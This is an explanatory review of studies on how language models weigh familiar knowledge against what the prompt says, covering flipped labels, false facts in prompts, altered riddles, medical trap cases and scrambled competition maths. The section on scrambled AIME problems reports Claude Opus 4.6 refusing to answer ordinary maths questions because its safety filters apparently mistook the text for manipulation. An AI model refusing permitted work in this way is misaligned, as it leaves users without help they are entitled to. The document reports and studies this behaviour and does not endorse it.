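Instruction tuning improved one of these abilities and weakened the other. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. It did better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. With swapped labels it did worse, and no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning made the models better at learning from examples but increased their reliance on ordinary meanings even more. This may be specific to Flan-PaLM's training, in which the labels always had their usual meanings, so ignoring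 those meanings never helped. Text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, was also trained to follow instructions, yet it overrode its prior better than any PaLM model.

Models that can follow flipped labels still tend to perform worse with them than with ordinary ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels, even when the prompts held as many examples as the tests allowed.

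None of these failures counts as entrenchment, because the models weren't told that the labels had changed. A model had to infer the change, and one that kept writing "positive" may not have done so. When Wang's prompts explicitly redefined "doctor" to mean "forest", a model with only 2 billion parameters preferred the new meaning.

### Training on arbitrary labels

If training on ordinary labels teaches a model to rely on their meanings, training on arbitrary labels should teach it to read the examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They trained Flan-PaLM on 22 sets of classification problems, after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with random numbers, words and strings of letters. A label such as "foo" gives no hint of the task, so the model can answer correctly only by working out from the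 examples what "foo" stands for.

Although the training included no flipped labels, it raised accuracy at following them by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 points at 62 billion and 34.0 points at 540 billion. This brought the models back to about the level of the original PaLM or slightly above it. Average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing, but on a few of the tasks the models clearly followed the new labels, which no Flan-PaLM model had done before.

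The training took only about an hour on 64 chips for the smallest model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest. After it, the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and normal labels fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the two larger models improved slightly. The researchers suggest that the small model had overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. The paired training for *Baba Is You* worked on a similar principle, because there too the model could not get the answer right from a word's usual meaning alone.

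### Passages that contradict what a model knows

A prompt can also contradict a fact that a model learned in training, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. Sometimes the model should follow the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training data predates that final needs to accept the correction. But a model that accepts every correction will also repeat any falsehood that someone puts in its prompt.

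*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes two well-known studies that seem to disagree about how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they have memorised. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the correct name with a wrong one. The models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time.

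Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that after a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still supports the original. Suppose a passage on the Eiffel Tower is edited to place it in Rome but still mentions the Seine and the French president. Those details support "Paris", so a model that predicts text from all of its context can be expected to favor that answer. A passage written from the start to support Rome would mention the Tiber instead. In terms of the earlier formula, fluent evidence increases the pull of the prompt, while a swapped name leaves part of the prompt pulling toward the original answer.

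The models in the two studies were about three years apart, so the type of passage may not explain the whole difference. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a better test by giving both kinds of evidence to the same 31 models. One was a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. The other was a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19.

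Some of that effect may have nothing to do with persuasion. When the researchers put a paragraph on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of false answers from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters rose from 29% to 93%. In the Pythia family, irrelevant text raised false answers about as much as supporting text did. In other families it often reduced them, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral models. Only the coherent passages raised false answers in every family.

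Arguments in the prompt can also change models' opinions. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine models published arguments on 107 contested issues, such as school uniforms and employer vaccine mandates. Without arguments, the models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 39% of model-issue pairs. With arguments, every model changed its stance on many issues, though some positions did not move even when all the arguments opposed them. On some issues, four models moved away from the side that all the arguments supported. In the most extreme case, arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12 points more likely to support a ban.

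### Prompts that say which source to use

In most of these experiments, the prompt did not tell the model whether to trust the passage. Jeripity Venkata asked five recent models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, each after a single false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. A person who hears a statement and then a question about it might also assume that the answer should come from the statement, so these results may not show that the models are gullible.

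A small change in the conversation made the same models more resistant. Jeripity Venkata let each model answer the question first, then presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed, and repeated the question. The share of false answers fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In this version, well-known facts were also harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer 84.6% of the time for subjects that few people looked up on Wikipedia and 53.8% of the time for subjects that many people looked up. The other four models showed the same trend. A stronger prior therefore makes a model's answer harder to change, but the difference was clearest once the model's own answer was part of the conversation.

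In the next test, the models followed the false sentence nearly every time when instructed to answer only from the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge instead, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) examined this failure more closely. They asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the facts on which it answered consistently. They then wrote passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model said that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

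When told to disregard the accompanying passage and use only its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of the questions correctly if the passage agreed with what it knew. Its accuracy fell to 71.8% when the passage contradicted that knowledge absurdly and to 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The model had already shown that it knew these facts, so ignorance cannot explain the drop.

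GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, relying on memory when instructed to use only the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when the passage agreed with the model's memory. That was the largest such gap among the six models, though the other five are much smaller models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Memory interfered with this task and the passage interfered with the other, so GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to favor either source consistently. Stronger wording in the instructions changed the overall scores but not how the three kinds of passage ranked.

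The conflict between the passage and the models' memory hardly mattered when the task was to copy out the sentence that contained the answer. Sun and colleagues also found that asking the models to explain their answers or restate the passage made them rely more on the passage. This improved their answers when they were supposed to use the passage and made them worse when they were supposed to use memory.

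Text can interfere with a model's memory without contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models dropped a correct answer in more than 60% of cases after reading a passage, including passages unrelated to the question.

### Do larger models rely more on memory?

Fouilhé and colleagues compared their 31 models by size, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Besides capitals, they tested official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). Kukreja and colleagues likewise found that false statements had less influence on larger base models.

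Part of the trend reflects larger models' greater knowledge rather than greater resistance to the prompt, because a model can't fall back on an answer it never learned. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named no authors correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt. The correlations with size were 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models with at least 1.4 billion parameters mostly knew, compared with about 0.8 for the other four subjects. Unlike the fallback rate, these correlations do not correct for what each model knows.

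As in the study by Kukreja and colleagues, the prompts contained no instruction to accept the false statement, so a larger model that answers "Warsaw" may simply be correcting an obvious error.

Other factors moved the results at least as much as size:

- **Post-training.** It reduced memorised answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 models. In Ministral models, it raised them by 20.9 points in the versions for following instructions and lowered them by 5.0 points in the versions for reasoning.
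- **Phrasing.** Changing the question to an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" shifted the share of memorised answers from Qwen3-14B by as much as 95 points.
- **How often people mention the country.** In 17 of the 31 models, names that appear often in text went with more memorised answers. The relation disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, possibly because they had so much training data (a reported 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia) that they had learned even the rarer facts thoroughly.

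The 2024 study ConflictBank may show the opposite effect of model size. According to Triedman and Shmatikov's summary, it found that larger models were more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. Wording alone had a 95-point effect, so two studies with different prompts could easily reach different conclusions about the same models.

### Attention heads for memory and context

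Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts. Each attention layer in a transformer contains many heads, which work in parallel and gather information from different earlier words. Some, called context heads, mostly help the model copy an answer from the prompt. Others, called memory heads, mostly help it produce a memorised answer. If this division were fixed, a developer could weaken the memory heads to make a model follow its prompt, or weaken the context heads to protect it against false text.

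Li and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that a head could switch from one role to the other after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Weakening a head that favours "Warsaw" after a bare false sentence might therefore make "London" more likely there but less likely after a longer passage. The effects of changing several heads also did not simply add up, so a developer can't work out the right combination by testing the heads one at a time. Li and colleagues propose a more robust, two-step method.

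Jeripity Venkata cites a 2025 study that identified two ways a model fails to use its context. In one, a head attends to the right word in the prompt but does not carry it through to the output. In the other, the feed-forward layers, which process the information the heads have gathered, overwrite the word with stored knowledge.

Fouilhé and colleagues converted the network's state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the probabilities of the memorised capital and the capital stated in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows where a preference between them becomes detectable, but not which components caused it.

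### Chess with knights and bishops swapped

Rules are harder to change than single facts, because one altered rule can affect every step of a problem. An early test by Wu and colleagues used chess openings. In the ordinary game, 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5 is legal, because the pawn moves have cleared a path for the bishops. If the knights and bishops swap starting squares, both bishop moves become illegal, because knights stand where those bishops normally start.

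The researchers generated 400 openings of four moves each. Half were legal only in ordinary chess and half only with the pieces swapped. They asked models from 2023 whether each opening was legal, sometimes under the ordinary rules and sometimes under the altered ones. To check comprehension, they also asked where the knights and bishops started.

GPT-4 gave the right starting squares every time. When it reasoned step by step, it correctly judged whether an opening was legal 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess but only 53.6% of the time with the pieces swapped. Without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 73.8% and 50.0%. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%.

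But GPT-4 did not simply ignore the new rule. Every opening had opposite answers under the two setups, so a model that kept applying ordinary chess with 87.8% accuracy would have scored about 12% on the altered version. The actual score could come from guessing, or from using the old setup on nearly half of the openings and the new one on the rest, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. The comprehension check established that GPT-4 could identify the new starting squares, but not that it could reason from them.

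Addition shows GPT-4's ability more clearly, because the researchers also tried teaching it the unusual version. They asked it to add two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, for instance, the digits go up to 8, so 8 + 1 is written "10". The table shows the percentage of sums GPT-4 got right, reasoning step by step in every case.

| Base | Could name the next number | Addition, no worked examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
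|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 60 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90 | 39 | 88 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91 | 57 | 87 |
| 16 | 100 | 74 | 89 |

GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. Worked examples removed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could evidently do much of the arithmetic it had got wrong without them. Wu and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the standard tasks usually scored higher on the altered ones. One exception was a test of map directions, where GPT-4 had the highest score on the standard version and the largest drop on the altered one.

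### Programs whose symbols change meaning

Models newer than GPT-4 have shown a similar weakness on programs. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 models short programs and a complete set of formal rules for running them, then asked for the final value of every variable (*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning 2026).

In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols. For example, the plus sign meant subtraction, the minus sign meant addition, and "less than" and "greater than" had each other's meanings. Another version replaced every operator and keyword with a character from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that hardly ever appears in training text. The model had to consult the rules in both versions, but it had to suppress a familiar meaning only in the swapped version.

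The researchers first checked that the models could read the rules. On multiple-choice questions that involved matching formal rules to plain descriptions, most models scored close to 100%, including on the swapped rules. The table shows the percentage of final results that selected models got right on human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines.

| Model | Ordinary symbols | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
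|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 77 | 8 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| DeepSeek version of Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

The DeepSeek version of Llama very nearly fits the definition of entrenchment. It could apply the rules to unfamiliar characters more than half the time, even though those characters made the programs longer for the model to read, but it got only 2% of the programs right when the symbols looked familiar. There is no count of how many wrong answers were the ones ordinary arithmetic would give, though it is hard to think of another explanation for a gap that large.

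Size was a poor predictor of performance on the swapped symbols. The two models with 70 billion parameters were among the worst, while QwQ, with 32 billion, scored 71%. The notation used for the rules also affected scores. The table uses a notation that describes each operation in one fairly large step. With a second notation that breaks each operation into smaller steps, QwQ's score on swapped symbols fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. Xu and colleagues similarly found that wording affected performance when they wrote the rules of *Baba Is You* as code.

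Gemini 2.5 Pro handled swapped symbols almost as well as ordinary ones, so language models don't inevitably fail in this way. The gap was wider on longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, its accuracy was 69% with ordinary symbols, 49% with new ones and 26% with swapped ones.

### A task on which new symbols were harder

Several of the same researchers reported what looks like the opposite result in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, September 2026). They tested smaller open models on an easier task, predicting whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On the programs written by people, swapped symbols lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and new symbols by 32.

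The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. The researchers planted five kinds: a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, an undeclared variable, division by zero, and taking a remainder after division by zero. Only division by zero involves a symbol whose meaning was swapped. A model could usually spot the other four while reading the program in the ordinary way. With new symbols, it had to look up what stood for "break" and "continue", and those two errors became harder to identify.

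The results by size fit this explanation. Three Ministral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, reasoning step by step, scored 54%, 77% and 91% with new symbols. With swapped symbols they scored 76%, 79% and 79%, and several other models also levelled off at around 80%. Programs with a division by zero made up one-sixth of the test, so a model that missed all of those and nothing else would score 83%. Accuracy on these programs dropped after the swap, which Marinov and colleagues attribute to the ordinary meaning of the division sign. If that is the main reason scores levelled off, the larger models became much better at using new symbols but still misread the division sign when its meaning was swapped.

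### New rules and contradicted rules

A model can therefore do well on unfamiliar rules without being able to set aside familiar ones. The log-odds of the instructed answer are $I - F$, where $I$ is the pull of the instruction and $F$ is the pull of the prior. For a character that the model has hardly ever seen, $F$ is close to zero, so even a modest $I$ is enough. If $I$ is 3, the instructed answer has a probability of about 95%. If the prompt instead redefines a plus sign for which $F$ is 6, the same instruction gives the right answer a probability of about 5%. A test with only new symbols or newly invented games would not show whether a model can set aside familiar rules.

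The same contrast appears with statements in plain language. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, told models to suppose that one event causes another and then asked a yes-or-no question about the consequences. Some suppositions added a new causal link, for example that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves Timmy's health. Others contradicted common knowledge, for example that heavy rain makes deserts expand. GPT-4o and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored at least 90% when the supposition agreed with common knowledge, between 60% and 75% when it added a new link, and close to 50%, the level of guessing, when it contradicted common knowledge.

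Questions like these require a model to override one fact while keeping others. If Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too, because it would still be in Paris. Yamin and colleagues saw models fail both by ignoring the supposition and by applying it too widely. They suspect that post-training contributes, since developers reward models for sticking to the facts.

The distinction between suppositions that add a fact and those that contradict one is not sharp. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model probably has a weak expectation that rain does not make children eat vegetables, which would explain why it had difficulty even with the added facts. Even so, after the researchers trained GPT-4o on 160 examples with worked reasoning, its accuracy rose to about 90% on suppositions that added a fact but improved only marginally on those that contradicted its prior knowledge.

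## Altered versions of well-known problems

When a test redefines a symbol or has a model suppose something false, the change is explicit. An altered puzzle is usually presented without any mention of the change, so the model has to detect it.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The familiar answer is to pull the lever. Misguided Attention, a public collection of altered puzzles, has a version in which the five people are already dead and the person on the side track is alive. Pulling the lever would then kill someone and save nobody, so the correct answer is to leave it alone. A model that recommends pulling it to save the five has fallen back on the familiar answer.

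Testers who use an altered trolley problem need to read a model's reasons as well as its verdict. Some people would refuse to pull the lever in the original problem too, so a model could repeat their argument and be right about the altered version by accident. A fallback rate also requires a solved standard version, and the original trolley problem has no agreed answer. Riddles work better because they have one.

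### Thirty riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain, but the text still ends with "How is this possible?"

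Nine models answered every riddle ten times, with their thinking modes off. One hundred adults at Princeton University answered six riddles each on paper. The models gave acceptable answers to 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. For the adults, the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

The scoring was lenient. An answer that named the horse Sunday still counted as correct on the altered riddle if it gave Monday as the day the cowboy left. But the comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the models had met many of these riddles in training, whereas the researchers excluded the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Participants who had never heard the riddle had no familiar answer to fall back on. In the chess experiments, by contrast, every expert knew the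 smothered mate. A fairer comparison would be with people who know the riddles by heart.

The researchers also measured how well each model had memorized the original riddles. They gave the model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked for the exact continuation. The table gives the percentage of riddles that each model reproduced almost word for word, followed by its accuracy.

| Model | Recited | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
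|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 98 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 75 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 74 | 51 |

Except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that knew the riddles best did worst on the altered versions. This pattern also held for individual riddles. The better a model could recite one, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that a stronger prior makes it harder for a model to depart from a familiar answer, at least when it answers without thinking first.

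Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones, so a model with strong recall does not always fall back on the familiar answer. In terms of the earlier formula, both models probably had a large pull towards the familiar answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to the changed words.

Comparisons between models from the same developer are also mixed. Anthropic's small model, Haiku, scored 23 points higher on the altered riddles than its much more capable Opus. Google's newer model scored 39 points higher than its older one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1.

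### Doctors and models on unusual cases

A doctor who misses the one unusual detail in a case could hurt someone. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduced M-ARC, 100 multiple-choice questions designed to produce the Einstellung effect. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Fifty-three of the questions include the option to seek more information before acting.

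Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 with 48%. Some errors were bizarre. When a question involved measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 chose to repeat the measurement and claimed it could be taken on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

M-ARC doesn't pair each question with a standard version, so it cannot measure a fallback rate. To limit errors from missing knowledge, Kim and colleagues used only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a medical graduate. But the five physicians who took the test missed a third of the questions on average, and on 20 questions, most of them chose the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, compared with 36% for the physicians. It was consistently right on nine of them, apparently because it took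 account of a constraint in the question that most of the physicians overlooked, so the physicians may have been showing the Einstellung effect.

In the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, larger models generally did better. Llama 3.1 was an exception, scoring lower at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion, though the researchers ran the larger model in a compressed form that may have lowered its score. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included M-ARC in a set of tests for 61 newer models and reports a mean M-ARC score of 36.8%. That average combines models of about 3 billion parameters with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so it shows that M-ARC is still hard for most models but not how well the best ones do.

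### Paired cases and the bias trap rate

A second medical test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), does provide matched pairs. It has 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a nearly identical trap case whose decisive symptoms point to a different disease. To make a pair, the researchers took a case for which two diagnoses were almost equally probable, identified the details that distinguished them, and had a language model replace those details with signs of the other disease.

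The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the fallback rate for these pairs. It was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.9% for GPT-5 and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Every pair had passed a check in which at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had to agree that the trap case supported the new diagnosis. Yet when these same models had to make the diagnosis themselves, they gave the old one in 46% to 61% of the trap cases whose controls they had solved. This suggests that many of the failures were not due to missing medical knowledge, though it does not prove that the models could have solved the cases, because confirming a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning ignored the decisive symptoms. In the rest, it acknowledged them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

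Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them. But they did not diagnose the cases blind, so there is no human score to compare with the models' results.

### Do stronger priors bring stronger blindness?

Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relation between model size and robustness. They nevertheless argue that the most capable models are especially vulnerable, because learning medical regularities better makes models overconfident in their first idea. They call this effect "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness".

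Their results offer some support. Across the ten general-purpose models, accuracy on the control cases correlates with the bias trap rate at about 0.76. The correlation falls to 0.60 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and is 0.49 when the five medical models are included. The samples are small, but the correlations are all positive, as the argument predicts.

The models' scores on this measure are hard to compare because, like any fallback rate, it divides by the number of control cases each model solved, and that number varied widely. GPT-5 solved 54% of the controls (about 2,900 cases), while the medical model Llama3-Med42-8B solved 6.5% (about 350). The study does not compare the models on the pairs they all solved.

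A model avoids the trap by giving any other diagnosis, even a wrong one. The last two columns of this table separate the right diagnoses from the wrong ones, using the accuracy on complete pairs that Chen and colleagues also report. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns cover only pairs whose control case the model solved.

| Model | Controls solved | Kept the old diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Gave the right new diagnosis | Gave some other wrong diagnosis |
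|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 37 | 21 | 42 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 7 | 44 | 18 | 38 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 66 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44 | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 43 | 28 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 61 | 20 | 19 |

Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, but only because it so often gave a third diagnosis that was also wrong. It recognised the new disease less often than GPT-5, which was about as good at this as any model in the table. GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that its knowledge made it miss the new disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the idea better, since it kept the old diagnosis more often than GPT-5 and found the new one less often.

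A solved control is also weaker evidence of skill here than in other paired tests, because the two diagnoses in each pair were almost equally probable at the start. A model that ignores the decisive symptoms and leans towards one of the two diseases will solve about half the controls by luck. It will then repeat each lucky answer on the trap case, for a trap rate of 100%. Such a model would look capable and deeply entrenched, although it never used the decisive symptoms.

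The study did not measure any model's priors, so the claim that greater capability strengthens priors, which then cause blindness, is an interpretation. The trap rate did not rise consistently with model size. It fell from 54% to 43% between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B and stayed there at 235 billion parameters, while in the Lingshu family it rose from 37% at 7 billion to 54% at 32 billion. The researchers' own diagnostic system is another counterexample. It adds a procedure for checking evidence and a store of worked cases from similar training pairs to Qwen3-32B, which raised accuracy on the controls from 40% to 69% and lowered the trap rate from 43% to 34%.

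Specialisation may be a better explanation than general capability. The three larger medical models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, had trap rates between 54% and 66%, compared with 43% and 45% for the two general-purpose models with 32 billion. Medical training might strengthen the usual associations between symptoms and diseases without making a model better at noticing exceptions, much as the theory of cognitive entrenchment describes in people. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only five models, from different developers.

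### The car-wash question across releases

A familiar way of answering can cause the same problem even when the question isn't based on a famous puzzle. In 2026, many people told chatbots that their car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Walking usually makes sense for short distances, but the car has to get to the car wash. The question spread widely after the company Opper tested a version of it on 53 models, most of which recommended walking.

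In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), the blogger chorrocks recorded 89 runs on consumer chatbots between March and May. Thirty-four runs failed outright. The other 55 reached the right answer, but many hedged or padded it, and only 18 were clean passes.

Newer releases did not reliably do better. In April, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its chain of thought, but then treated the question as a riddle and switched to a wrong one. In May it again treated the question as a riddle but answered correctly. Mistral's older model was right in two of three modes in March, but its replacement was right in none in May. GPT-5.4 recommended walking in both months. Among the Qwen models, a 27-billion-parameter version passed in both of its modes, while the larger Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three.

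With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. But GPT-5.2 answered correctly when chorrocks asked it through Microsoft's Copilot, using a longer prompt that told it not to search for anything. The product and the prompt can apparently matter as much as the model.

These results are anecdotal. Most configurations had one run per round, and chatbots choose their words partly at random, so some of the changes between releases could be luck. The question also became famous, so later models' training data may have included it along with the right answer. A model that learned to say "drive" from discussions of the test has learned another familiar answer without getting better at noticing exceptions.

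*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using unfamiliar questions. It has 100 questions of 20 kinds, including one about whether to google the troubleshooting steps when the internet is down. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question several times. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3%. The newer generation did clearly better, although within each generation the smaller model did about as well as the larger.

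Questions like the car-wash one were among the hardest. The eight models averaged 40% on them, and GPT-4o scored 0%. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each, improving results on some kinds of question and worsening them on others. Each kind has only five questions, so the differences between kinds are rough. Tang did not formally test people, and the questions have no standard versions to compare against, so the scores do not separate fallback from other errors.

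### Competition problems in scrambled text

The alterations so far have changed the right answer, but another approach changes only how a problem looks. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or mixed two problems together letter by letter. Where a problem needed decoding, the prompt explained how. The numbers, the logic and the final answer stayed the same.

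Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell far more for open models, whose developers publish the weights, dropping by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. On AIME 2024 problems written back and forth in rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. When the same text ran up and down in columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen scored about 1%.

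Claude Opus 4.6's performance also dropped, by 52% on average, but mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

The open models' failures probably have little to do with entrenchment, because a model that recited the original solution to a scrambled problem would be right. The test mostly measures decoding, which is difficult for models because they process text in chunks of several letters. A reply also counted as a failure if it reached the length limit before giving an answer.

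One of the 13 changes does resemble an instruction to override a habit. It swaps words for their opposites and defines each swap, so that "most" means "least" and "antiprime" means "prime". All the models did relatively well on this change and the others that only substituted or added words. GPT-5.4 was already close to solving the whole test in spring 2026, and newer models have come out since.

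### When the familiar answer is a reasonable reading

Many of these failures may be sensible readings of unclear prompts. The clearest example comes from a study of school mathematics.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of primary-school word problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Models did worse on the variants than on the originals. In another version, the researchers added a clause with a number that should not affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and other models lost up to 65 percentage points. Textbook word problems seldom include a number the solver does not need, so a model might use the extra number out of habit.

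The first result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of those cases. The original result was also not strong evidence about scale. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that all but one of the open models in the Apple study had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

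*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that March of the test with added clauses. Apple had not released its items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, GPT-4o and two Claude models lost about as much accuracy as models had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 items. On those, the models scored at most two points below their normal accuracy, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

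One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A sensible reader would adjust the score. A model that does so has not ignored an instruction, because nothing in the prompt ruled out that answer.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative. The rerun used the 2024 version, so later progress cannot explain why its drop disappeared. The choice of items must explain it, which suggests that unclear clauses also caused much of the original drop.

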